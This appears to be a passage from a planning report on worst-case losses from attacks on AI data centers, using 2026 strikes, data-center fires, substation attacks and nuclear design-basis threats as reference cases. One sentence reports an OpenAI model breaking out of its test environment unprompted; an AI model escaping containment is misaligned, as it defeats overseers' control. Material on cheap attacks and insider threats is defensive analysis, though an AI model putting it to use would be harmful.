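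MiroHost could not say when its Kyiv site would return. ITLDC decided that its damaged site was too unsafe to keep using, and described the recovery in *UA2.IEV*. It had kept quick backup copies inside the data center and slower ones in separate storage. The local copies are meant for a failed machine and were useless once the whole site was unavailable, so engineers restored from the slower copies at other locations. About 70% of one current type of virtual server was running again by September 25. By September 28, five days after the strike, ITLDC had moved all the services on its current virtual server platform. Older virtual servers and the physical machines that customers rented needed other procedures.

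Russia continued to attack data centers in Kyiv that week. It struck a site belonging to the telecom company Cosmonova on September 25 and again the next day. The company has since said the site will never reopen, according to Mediasat's *Cosmonova loses its Kyiv data center for good* (2026). After the second hit, Cosmonova started restoring all its services from remote backup sites. For a time, the authorities restricted even its own staff's access to the ruins, so it could not immediately tell customers what had happened to their equipment there. Several television channels suspended broadcasts or had technical problems on the day of the second strike.

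Datagroup, a national telecom operator, fared better. Strikes badly damaged its Kyiv data center on September 25, but it kept all its customers' data and moved the work to reserve sites, according to Channel 24's *Россия нанесла удар по дата-центру киевского провайдера Data Group*. At least two Kyiv buildings appear to be lost permanently or indefinitely. The accounts of MiroHost, Cityhost and Cosmonova don't make clear how much customer data was lost with those buildings.

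The number of buildings hit is also uncertain. InternetUA's *РФ атакувала дата-центри і спричинила перебої з інтернетом* (2026) repeats another operator's list of six internet and hosting companies that suffered severe damage within two days. Several companies can keep equipment in one data center, so fewer than six sites could have been damaged.

### Yandex

Ukrainian drones struck Yandex's data centers in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. The strikes completely halted Sasovo and Vladimir and disabled part of Kaluga, according to Habertürk's *Yandex, veri merkezlerine saldırıların ardından finansal tahminlerini geri çekti* (2026). The three sites are in different regions of Russia and were half of Yandex's six data centers. The Kaluga campus has a capacity of 63 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

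Yandex runs many of the services that Russians use every day. The attacks disrupted its cloud storage, taxi and food delivery businesses, and Martin reports that they also disrupted email, payments and navigation. The independent outlet The Insider reports in *«Яндекс» эвакуировал свои суперкомпьютеры на новые площадки после атак украинских беспилотников* that some government systems also failed.

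Yandex recovered much faster than Amazon. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the key functions of all its services were available again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Engineers were still working on the rest. Yandex was faster probably partly because it still had three undamaged sites and could move its own services there, whereas Amazon relied on thousands of separate decisions by customers. Experts quoted in the newspaper Kommersant estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, far longer than it took to restore the services.

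Yandex was still assessing the financial effects of the strikes at the end of October. It withdrew its 2026 forecasts of about 20% revenue growth and about 350 billion rubles in adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). This suggests that the company could not yet estimate its loss precisely, though it doesn't give planners a loss figure.

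On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84% was lost because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates from Yandex's 2025 results that the missing data could amount to about 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said that customers who used its backup tools lost no data.

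An average loss of 2.84% can understate the loss to an individual customer. A customer who kept everything on the destroyed equipment, with no other copy, may have lost all of it. The same is true of a company that kept its only copy of a model there.

### Yandex's supercomputers

Damage to Yandex's supercomputers is unconfirmed. The company has three, which it uses to run its services and train language models. Two stood in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, the two sites that stopped working completely, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). All three use Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. In June 2026, they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

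On October 16, before Yandex had commented on the machines' condition, Martin wrote that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI because sanctions would make the chips hard to replace. On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines had survived undamaged and that it was setting them up at new locations. Nobody independent appears to have checked this. The company had an interest in reassuring investors and users, and an August decree allowed the state to take over poorly protected facilities. But moving the machines would have made little sense if the strikes had destroyed most of them. It seems possible that some parts were damaged and Yandex didn't disclose it, but the loss of all three machines seems unlikely.

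Even if Yandex's account is completely accurate, the attacks probably stopped two of the supercomputers for at least 18 days and the third for at least 15. Sasovo halted on October 8 and Vladimir on October 11, and Yandex was still installing the machines elsewhere on October 26, with no date for a restart. These dates don't show how much training was lost, which would depend on the last checkpoint. For an AI company, the most relevant part of the case may be that losing the use of a building can stop training even when the chips survive.

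### Sberbank

On October 14, Ukrainian drones struck Sberbank's data center in Balakovo. The bank confirmed the attack but said all its systems were working normally, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report. No outage or data loss was reported. Sberbank did not say how badly the strike damaged the building or whether it hit any computing equipment.

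The lack of disruption may be because Sberbank's site was not yet doing much. That is a simpler explanation than the one some Russian commentators gave, which was that Sberbank protected its sites better than Yandex. Martin describes the site as under construction, and Russian state media said in 2024 that it would house the country's largest supercomputer, which is due to start work in 2027. Reuters calls it Russia's biggest data center, but its size doesn't show how much work it was doing on the day of the strike. Without that information, the case is not evidence that a busy data center would keep running after a similar strike.

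It does suggest a separate loss to plan for on a growing campus. A strike on an unfinished building may destroy equipment or delay the opening without interrupting any service. A plan that measures the worst case only by its effect on current users would miss these losses.

### Later strikes in Ukraine

The attacks continued after mid-November. Russia's defense ministry said in late November that drones had hit the server rooms of a data center belonging to MKM Telecom, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*. The ministry then claimed a strike on a data center in Dnipro in the early hours of December 2. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) could not establish how severe the damage was or whether the site could be repaired.

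The same article lists ministry claims of strikes on at least half a dozen other Ukrainian data centers in September and October, including sites owned by telecom companies and a bank. These claims make it harder to treat the better-documented attacks as isolated events, but they contain too little detail about outages or lost data to change a bound on the worst case.

### Bounds from the cases

The figures below are the most severe results with reasonably good support. The last column gives the minimum an operator in a comparable war zone should assume when calculating its own bound.

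| Loss | Most severe documented result | Minimum planning assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sites lost together | Drones hit three Yandex sites in four days, halting two and part of the third. Three Amazon sites suffered damage within about a day. | Three sites of one operator in the same week |
| Time until the site returns | Parts of Amazon's UAE region were still out after nearly eight months. Cosmonova's Kyiv site will never reopen. | More than eight months, or permanent loss |
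| Time until services return elsewhere | ITLDC needed five days for its current virtual servers. Yandex needed three weeks for key functions. | Three weeks, if copies and working sites remain |
| Permanent data loss | Amazon could not recover data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region. | All data without a copy outside the region |

Recovery times for sites and services need separate bounds. Cosmonova lost its building for good but could restore services from backups, and Yandex brought back its main functions long before it could expect to replace its equipment. If an operator has no spare capacity elsewhere, its services may stay down as long as the site does. An AI company may have more trouble finding thousands of linked accelerators than a web host would have finding ordinary servers, so three weeks could be much too optimistic an estimate for resuming training.

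The cases provide little evidence of how many buildings an attacker could destroy on one campus. On the invented campus, that assumption made the difference between a $2 billion loss and a $4 billion loss. Strikes at Kaluga took several parts of a large campus offline, but an offline building may be intact. Counting the Yandex strikes as the destruction of three whole campuses would greatly exaggerate the property loss.

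The 2026 strikes are too few to estimate how often such attacks happen, and they all come from two wars. An operator far from any fighting can use them to judge how severe an attack could be, but not how likely one is. They also show little about covert sabotage, because the attackers used drones and missiles and the damage was immediately obvious.

Nearly all the information comes from the companies or governments involved. Attackers have reasons to exaggerate the damage, and owners have reasons to play it down. The most trustworthy statements are probably those that embarrass the people making them, such as Amazon's admission that it could not recover data and Yandex's that it had lost 2.84%. Sberbank's report of normal service, Yandex's report of undamaged supercomputers and Iran's claim to have destroyed the Bahrain site deserve more caution.

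The sites also differ from those that train the most advanced models. Most were general cloud, hosting or telecom facilities. Yandex's supercomputers trained AI models, but on chips several generations old. The Kaluga campus's 63 MW, which may include cooling, is about a sixteenth of the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for New Carlisle. Six months to replace the damaged equipment at Yandex is therefore a poor guide to how long rebuilding a gigawatt campus would take, since that would require far more chips, transformers and cooling equipment at once.

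No attack is known to have destroyed a frontier training campus. Planners have to estimate the worst case from the campus's own equipment and repair times, and can use the 2026 cases only to reject estimates that are clearly too low. For example, an operator in a war zone that promises to reopen a badly damaged campus within a month would need to explain why it expects to recover so much faster than Amazon.

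## Using accidents and attacks on other infrastructure as reference cases

Planners can also use accidents at ordinary data centers and attacks on the power grid and nuclear plants as reference cases. These cases have some advantages over the 2026 strikes. Independent investigators have examined some of them, and where repairs are complete, the length of the outage is known. But a figure from a web host or a substation can be much too low or too high for an AI campus, so planners need a method for adapting it.

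### Four steps for transferring a case

1. Match the damage mechanism. The planner works out what physically did the damage, such as fire or a loss of power, and checks whether the AI facility could suffer the same thing. An accident can stand in for an attack here, because a battery fire spreads in much the same way whatever started it.
2. Scale for size and density. It is usually safer to transfer proportions, such as the share of a building that burned, than sums of money. AI servers cost more and draw more power per rack than the ordinary servers in most past cases.
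3. Adjust for an attacker who can repeat or combine blows, for example by returning during the repairs or striking the backup site too.
4. State what does not carry over, so that nobody later treats the whole case as a forecast.

### The battery fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out in a fifth-floor server room at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The workers had not cut the power properly, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*, and police referred 19 people to prosecutors, including the head of the agency that runs the center. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that the fire burned into the next day and destroyed 384 battery packs.

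The fire destroyed 96 government systems. Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that the government shut down 647 as a precaution. Two weeks later, the government raised its count of affected systems to 709, more than seven times the number destroyed. Sakshi Post says the government faced criticism for the revision.

Officials first expected full recovery from the South Korean data center fire to take two weeks. Four days after the fire, they raised the estimate to at least four weeks because they had to move the destroyed systems to another center in Daegu, according to Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*. Full recovery took 95 days, nearly seven times the first estimate.

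| Date in 2025 | Systems restored | Share of the total at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 91 of 647 | 14% |
| October 7 | 163 of 647 | 25% |
| October 12 | 260 of 709 | 37% |
| November 14 | More than 640 of 709 | Over 90% |
| December 30 | All 709 | 100% |

The government restored the most important services first. By September 30 it had brought back 20 of the 36 it considered essential, so the overall restoration rate of 14% made the situation look worse than it was for most citizens.

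Backups did not prevent the long outage. Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, but according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, none had disaster recovery, meaning standby servers that could take over the work. Restoring a system from a backup still requires finding machines to run it on. The one system without a backup was G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files. The government judged its 858 terabytes difficult to recover, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*.

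The damage mechanism applies well to AI facilities, which also keep large banks of batteries. To scale the case to the invented campus, a planner could assume that a fire in one hall stops the whole building. Each $2 billion building there has four halls, so the property loss would still be $0.5 billion, but all four halls would stop computing. Some of the undamaged halls might restart quickly. The burned hall could take longer than the 95 days in the South Korean case, because the government there had another center to move into, which an AI company might not have.

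An attacker could also have struck Daegu, or returned to Daejeon. The government now plans to run each of its 76 most important systems at two centers so that it can recover within an hour. But an official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* expects the foundation for recovering from a large failure to be ready only by the end of 2027, more than two years after the fire. A planner should therefore assume that a second attack could come before the operator has fixed the weaknesses that the first one exposed.

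The G-Drive loss does not apply to a company that keeps working copies elsewhere. The number of terabytes lost is also a poor guide to value, because a company's only copy of a leading model would fit into a small fraction of that space and could be worth far more.

### The OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

The French cloud company OVHcloud had five separate buildings in Strasbourg, one not yet in use, when a fire started in the early hours of March 10, 2021. The fire destroyed one building, SBG2, and four of the 12 rooms in neighboring SBG1, and damaged the space between SBG2 and a third building. Nobody was hurt. BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, describes the fire in *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable.

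In the OVHcloud fire, flames appeared almost simultaneously in batteries and a power converter on the ground floor. The rooms had fire detectors but no automatic extinguishing system. Firefighters arrived at 00:59, 24 minutes after the first alarm, and took until 10:02 to put the fire out. Emergency power to SBG2 stayed on until 01:13, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*. BEA-RI also blames the building's design and the water supply, which consisted of one public main and one hydrant. A fireboat had to help. At the time of the report, court-appointed experts were still investigating why the equipment caught fire.

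This case is a good argument for the EPA-style rule of ignoring firefighters when calculating a worst case. The brigade came quickly and the building still burned down. It also casts doubt on the assumption that a gap between buildings will stop a fire. A planner can test that assumption by applying the Strasbourg proportions to the invented campus:

- One building burns down, which costs $2 billion.
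- The fire destroys a third of one neighbor, which adds about $0.67 billion.
- The bound for a single fire rises from $2 billion to about $2.67 billion.

If an attacker starts fires in two buildings and each fire spreads to a different neighbor, the bound is about $5.3 billion instead of $4 billion. An operator that can show its buildings are much farther apart than those in Strasbourg, or have better fire walls, could reasonably keep the lower figures.

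OVHcloud's financial loss is much less useful. BEA-RI's estimate, in the millions of euros, covers only direct damage to the buildings, not equipment or customers' losses. Multiplying it by the number of buildings on an AI campus would give a total that is far too low.

Some customers lost data, according to ITPro's *Investigation underway into cause of OVH data centre fire*, and OVHcloud told customers to start their disaster recovery plans. A backup inside SBG2 would have burned with the original. A copy in an undamaged building might have been temporarily inaccessible, because OVHcloud shut down power and other utilities across the site for safety checks. A checkpoint in the next building is therefore probably not a sufficient backup for an AI company.

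### The rifle attack on Metcalf

At about 1 a.m. on April 16, 2013, unknown attackers fired rifles at the Metcalf substation in California, which helps supply Silicon Valley with electricity. In 20 minutes they disabled 17 transformers and caused an estimated $15 million in damage, according to Marketplace (2023). Cell service failed, but grid operators rerouted electricity and prevented a major blackout.

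Attacks on smaller substations have had worse effects on customers. Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* (2023) describes an attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 that left 45,000 customers without power for an extended period. Later that month, attackers hit four substations around Tacoma, Washington, in an alleged burglary scheme, and about 30,000 customers lost power. These were local distribution substations with little security. The number of people who lose power therefore depends heavily on whether the grid can supply them by another route, and repair costs are a poor indicator of that number.

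The wider grid coped with the Metcalf attack because it could route power around the damaged substation. An AI campus that gets all its electricity through one substation cannot do that, so its planner should assume the same equipment damage as at Metcalf but not the same mild outcome. A campus with two independent connections, each able to carry the full load, could rely on the second if only one attack occurs. If the design basis threat includes simultaneous attacks, the planner has to assume that both connections fail.

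Metcalf also led federal regulators to approve mandatory physical security standards for important parts of the US transmission system in November 2014. These standards did not cover the local substations in Moore County and Tacoma. An AI operator should therefore find out which standard, if any, covers the substation it depends on before assuming someone else has protected it.

### Zaporizhzhia and the loss of outside power

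The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southeastern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian forces have occupied it since March 2022. The reactors are shut down, but their cooling and safety systems still need electricity, and the plant has repeatedly lost all outside power during the war. Each time, it has relied on diesel generators until engineers reconnected a line. In autumn 2025, one outage lasted about a month.

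An AI campus in a war zone could lose its power lines in the same way, and again after every repair. Its planner should allow for several outages, some lasting weeks, and for fighting that delays fuel deliveries and repair crews.

Running on backup power is much harder for a large AI campus than for a shut-down nuclear plant, which needs only a small fraction of the electricity. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so a campus drawing 1,000 MW would burn about 250,000 liters an hour. That is 6 million liters a day, or about 200 road tankers. Even with enough generators, an operator probably couldn't run the whole campus on diesel for a month. It is more realistic to assume that training stops when the stored fuel runs out, if not before.

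Shutting down has very different consequences at a nuclear plant and a data center. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material is still decaying. Without cooling, it can eventually melt and release radioactivity far beyond the plant. The fuel at Zaporizhzhia has cooled for years, which gives operators more time if power fails, but it still needs powered cooling. Chips stop producing heat once they are switched off. A power loss at a data center mainly interrupts service, though it could perhaps also destroy property and data if equipment fails during the shutdown. The nuclear case is therefore a useful reference for power supply, but not for harm to people outside the site.

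### Harm to people near an AI facility

The main danger to neighbors comes from the energy that a facility stores or generates. Damage to the servers alone would probably do little direct harm outside the site. BEA-RI notes that French environmental rules treated the generators and battery-charging equipment in Strasbourg as potentially hazardous installations, but not the servers.

Burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, and smoke from a large battery store could force people nearby to stay indoors or leave. Water used on the fire can carry pollution off the site. Firefighters in Strasbourg used nearly 4,000 liters of foam concentrate, and OVHcloud had the runoff tested afterwards. The local prefect then ordered further tests to assess the environmental effects.

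Backup generators run on diesel, which can burn or leak into soil and rivers. In 2016, OVHcloud declared 12.5 MW of generators in Strasbourg. A campus that backed up a 1,000 MW load with generators would need at least 80 times that capacity, and probably far more fuel. OVHcloud's declaration was out of date by the time of the fire because the company had added buildings, generators and batteries. AI campuses often grow while they are operating, so a planner who relies on the original permit could easily underestimate the danger.

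Some AI campuses generate their own electricity from gas. An attack on the turbines or the pipeline could cause a fire or explosion, and the number of people at risk would depend on how much gas escapes before someone shuts off the supply. For gas, fuel and batteries, planners can adapt the EPA's calculation for chemical plants, starting from the largest quantity stored in one place. If the design basis threat allows for several simultaneous attacks, the calculation would have to include several stores.

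A nearby power station can be more dangerous than anything the AI operator owns. Sberbank's data center in Balakovo, for example, is near a nuclear plant. A weapon aimed at such a data center could miss and hit the plant, or damage the lines that both sites use. If the worst case for neighbors comes from the station, better fire walls around the data halls will not reduce it. The AI operator cannot calculate a reactor accident itself and should use the station's emergency analysis.

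An attack can affect people much farther away if a campus suddenly disconnects from the grid and destabilizes it.

### Famous disasters and attacks that did little

Planners know about Daejeon and Strasbourg because the fires there did so much damage. Such cases probably include unusually many sites with weak protections, like Daejeon, which lacked standby servers. A bound based on them could be too high for a better-protected campus, and its operator might spend far too much preparing for that worst case.

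The usual remedy is to include attacks that failed or did little. US utilities reported more than 2,800 physical threats to the electricity industry's information-sharing center in 2023, according to E&E News' *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid*, but only about 3% of threats and attacks have any effect on the grid, which would be roughly 84 incidents that year. Planners who had read only about Metcalf and Moore County would probably guess a higher share.

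Such counts depend partly on what gets reported. The 2023 total was more than 1,000 higher than the year before, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation attributed the rise largely to better information sharing. In the western grid, WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) counted 220 physical security incidents in 2024, up from 107, mostly because one entity reported many more minor ones. The total includes theft, vandalism and suspicious activity, so it is not a count of serious attempts to cause a blackout. Data center owners may also have little reason to publicize an attack that failed.

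Adding mild cases to a collection lowers the average effect of an attack but doesn't change the most severe case. Whether that case should set the bound depends on the planner's rule. If the rule is to ignore active safeguards, a fire that sprinklers put out is no reason to lower the bound. The fire can still help an insurer estimate how often a fire becomes a disaster, or help an operator decide whether sprinklers are worth buying.

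It helps to choose a rule for selecting cases before looking at their outcomes. A planner could collect every reported battery fire at a data center over the past ten years, including those that burned a single cabinet. For each severe case, the planner would ask whether the AI facility shares the conditions that made it severe. A planner for a site with one hydrant and no automatic extinguishing system has good reason to use the Strasbourg fire. The planner might still use it for a site without those weaknesses, but would have to explain what could make that site's protections fail.

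## Deciding which attackers to plan for

The worst-case loss on the invented campus depends largely on how many buildings an attacker can hit at once. Security planners can't determine that number from past cases, because it depends on who might attack. They record their answer in the site's design basis threat, a description of the attackers the site plans for. Nuclear regulators have used design basis threats for decades, and an AI operator can learn from both their methods and their mistakes.

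### How nuclear regulators describe an attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, lists 20 attributes of attackers for governments to consider. They include the attackers' number, weapons and tools, technical skills, money, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. Another is help from insiders. A passive insider only provides information, while an active one takes part in the attack, for example by letting the others in.

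The government writes the description, and operators can comment on it. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the regulator first pool what they know. They then drop attackers who lack the ability or motive to do serious harm and group the rest into types. Finally, they adjust the description for policy concerns such as cost and tailor it to particular sites.

The IAEA warns officials not to drop an attacker from the list just because the site's present defenses would stop the attack, since an operator might later remove any defense that the threat description doesn't call for. It also advises them to hesitate before dropping a highly capable attacker who seems to have no motive.

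The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* contains the public part of the US version. It requires reactor operators to prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, who may have inside help, and who may arrive as one group or several. Operators must also prepare for insiders, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks.

People can disagree about how many attackers to plan for even after an attack has been thoroughly investigated. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons secret. When it revised the rule, some members of the public wanted the number to be comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) records that the agency disagreed because one official report had counted four separate hijackings that day. The FBI, however, counted a single act by four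 teams.

The IAEA suggests reviewing the description every 12 to 18 months, for example, and after any event that significantly changes the threat. Since 1979, the NRC has periodically reviewed threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It can update the secret details without rewriting the public rule, as long as those details stay within the rule's scope.

### Where the operator's duty ends

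No company can fight off an army, so a government has to decide which attackers are its responsibility. The IAEA recommends setting a threshold of attacker capability. Operators take the lead against attackers below it and the state against those above it, though the operator may still help limit the damage.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks nuclear operators to defend against the strongest attackers that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle. The law limits the weapons private guards can use, which limits what the NRC can expect of them.

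Under a separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company applying for a reactor license doesn't have to protect specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Regulators adopted the rule because of concerns that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. A newer set of reactor regulations includes a similar exemption, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts*.

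The exemption is narrower than it sounds. According to the NRC, the design basis threat concerns what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsor. Guards must therefore be ready for any small armed team that fits the description.

Several commenters on the 2007 rule wanted a clear line between the company's duties and the government's. The NRC replied that such a line was neither possible nor desirable. It expects guards to keep responding to an attack that exceeds the design basis threat, though with declining effectiveness, while police and federal agencies help. This may work at a nuclear plant, where the guards, the police and the regulator have planned together. If an AI operator leaves the line vague, it and the air force might each assume that the other will deal with drones.

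The US list also doesn't include attacks from the air, a gap that matters more for AI facilities since the 2026 strikes. When the NRC proposed the rule, it considered airport and airline security the best protection against such attacks. In its guide, the IAEA does tell governments to consider drones and missiles. An AI operator that copied the US list would leave out the weapons that did the damage in the Gulf, Kyiv and Russia.

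### A version for AI facilities

A design basis threat for an AI facility could have four tiers: protesters and criminals, insiders, organized groups, and states. The example below splits states into two rows because covert sabotage and open war require very different defenses. The assumptions are illustrative, and a real operator would keep the details confidential.

| Attackers | Assumption | Operator's main duty | Government's main duty |
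|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters and criminals | A few people with ordinary tools and no inside help | Keep them out of the buildings | Send police |
| Insiders | One employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access | Limit what one person can do, and detect misuse | Help with background checks |
| Organized groups | Trained people who attack two buildings at once, with inside help and a cyberattack | Delay them and contain the damage | Provide warnings and an armed response |
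| States acting covertly | Long preparation, recruited staff and tampered equipment | Detect tampering and keep clean copies of models | Provide intelligence and catch spies |
| States at war | Repeated drone or missile strikes on the whole campus | Protect staff and recover elsewhere | Provide air defense |

The table gives the number of simultaneous attacks to plan for, which the earlier rule didn't specify. A planner who ignores active safeguards and assumes that fire doesn't spread between buildings would estimate that a criminal or insider who starts one fire can destroy $2 billion of property on the four-building campus. An organized group can destroy $4 billion, and a state at war $8 billion. Property damage doesn't measure the harm from covert sabotage, because a state may corrupt a model without destroying any buildings.

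Insiders deserve their own tier because many defenses work only against outsiders. An employee already has a badge, a password and a reason to be there. The IAEA notes that an attacker may take a job at a site to misuse the access later, and that existing staff can turn hostile or give in to coercion.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) focuses on staff with family or financial ties to China, including US citizens. A planner who relied on nationality or family ties would miss a disgruntled technician or an employee bribed by criminals. Limiting what any single employee can do is probably better, since it helps whatever the person's motive.

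AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could also be a source of intrusion. Perrigo's Time magazine article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one of Harris and Harris's examples, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment without being asked to.

### RAND's attacker categories

Much of the work on attackers who target AI companies starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It divides attackers into five categories:

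1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals looking for easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading state cyber agencies on routine operations.
5. The most capable state agencies on their top-priority operations.

The weakest attacker in this scheme is comparable to one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Each category of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company reaches a level when it can probably stop attackers in the matching category.

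According to Harris and Harris, the recommendations for SL5 include keeping models on a completely isolated network, inspecting devices regularly and formally verifying key hardware. A former Israeli intelligence operative told them that reaching this level would be "really hard".

RAND designed the scale around model theft, so it doesn't measure protection against physical destruction. A company could reach SL5 and still lose a building to a drone. The categories also barely cover war, when a state may care more about destroying a site quickly than about staying undetected. A planner can use them to define attackers' computer skills in each tier but has to describe the physical attack separately.

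A more recent RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), addresses who should set and enforce the requirements. It examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines four approaches for AI developers: mandatory government standards, security conditions for selling to the federal government, certification run by the industry, and voluntary cooperation.

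Of the options they compare, Mitch and colleagues expect mandatory standards to offer the best protection against states, at the highest cost to the industry. Voluntary cooperation would cost companies least, but protection would vary between them. Under mandatory standards, a new institute in the US Commerce Department would oversee developers of high-risk models, and the requirements would include explicit goals for protection against states. Such an institute could also write a common design basis threat, though it would need help from the armed forces on physical attacks.

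In 2026, Clancy and Naugle included electricity, water and accelerators among the resources that a rival state could try to degrade. A state attacker may therefore never come near the campus, and a description of attackers that covers only intruders would miss this.

### Could $20,000 stop a $2 billion site?

An attacker may not need much money to stop a large data center. Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, claim that someone with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of operation for more than six months.

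The claim combines estimates from different people. An unnamed special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000, if the attacker already had the necessary parts. They then asked how long repairs would take from the data center's security lead, also unnamed, who answered "A year? Six months at least." The $30,000 figure appears in a footnote to a different quotation. Harris and Harris later use that quotation as an example of another weakness, so the range may cover two different attacks.

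The public version of the report omits the method, the component, part of the security lead's answer and all of its footnote. Harris and Harris write that they were asked to withhold the details because the weaknesses were so serious and so cheap to exploit. They also randomized the length of the gaps in the text.

Journalists could not check the claim either. Perrigo explains that Time saw only a redacted copy of the report. According to Harris and Harris, the full text circulated in the White House, which did not respond to Time's request for comment. OpenAI told Perrigo that some of the report's claims appeared outdated, but it was responding to claims about model theft, not the cheap attack.

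An outsider verifying the estimate would need to know whether the site had a spare component, whether it could run at reduced capacity without the original, and how long a replacement would take to arrive. The security lead's answer sounds more like a quick guess than the result of a study. The cost figure also seems to leave out the attackers' training and preparation, which could be worth far more than their equipment.

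The length of the outage is at least plausible. Harris and Harris report that many critical components have waiting times of several years, and parts of Amazon's UAE region were still out of service nearly eight months after the strikes there. However, a state at war carried out those strikes, so they don't support the claim about cost.

Harris and Harris also told Perrigo that an attempted attack on a component of a similar data center would have stopped the site for months if it had succeeded. They didn't identify the site or the component, so a planner can't use the attempt as a reference case.

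The $20,000 figure is a good reason not to exclude attackers merely because they have little money, but a planner should not use it in calculations. The operator can test the idea privately, since it knows its own spares and delivery times. Harris and Harris recommend bringing in people with experience of such operations while a site is still being designed. One operator they interviewed thought that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

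### When a data center becomes a military target

A state at war has more reason to attack a data center if its enemy's armed forces use it. Since 2022, the US Defense Department has been able to buy cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a joint contract. Clancy and Naugle compare national AI power with air power, which depends on airfields and aircraft carriers that an enemy can find and hit. AI similarly depends on data centers, which are physical targets.

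The law of armed conflict sets conditions for such an attack. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a similar test. A commercial data center that processes drone video for an army could meet both conditions, even if most of its customers are civilians, while one that only streams films would not.

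Even when a site that civilians use is a lawful target, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how far civilian harm includes indirect effects, such as a hospital losing access to patient records.

Sites that train AI models are a harder case. An army might one day use the finished model, but the vague future benefit of destroying it is probably not a definite military advantage. The argument for an attack is stronger if the armed forces ordered the model or already use earlier versions.

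An operator could keep military work in a separate building or on a separate site, which would weaken the legal case for attacking the rest. This helps only if the enemy knows about the separation and believes it. Cloud software can move work between buildings, so an enemy may suspect all of them. A planner shouldn't rely on a government's lawyers to stop a strike, and should include war in the design basis threat even for a site with no military customers.

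### Sabotage to stop a rival's AI

States might also have a reason to attack in peacetime, as AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. With control, it could dominate them, and without it, everyone could suffer. Its rivals would therefore try to stop the project first. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. Because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, each state would expect its own attempt to fail and would hold back.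 Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

The danger to a frontier training campus may depend on how advanced its models are, and could rise sharply without a war. Critics have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent.

One problem is that a rival has to know when a project is getting dangerously close to superintelligence, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can show a large campus, but not what its chips are computing or whether researchers have found a much more efficient method. A rival could fail to notice in time, or attack because of a false alarm.

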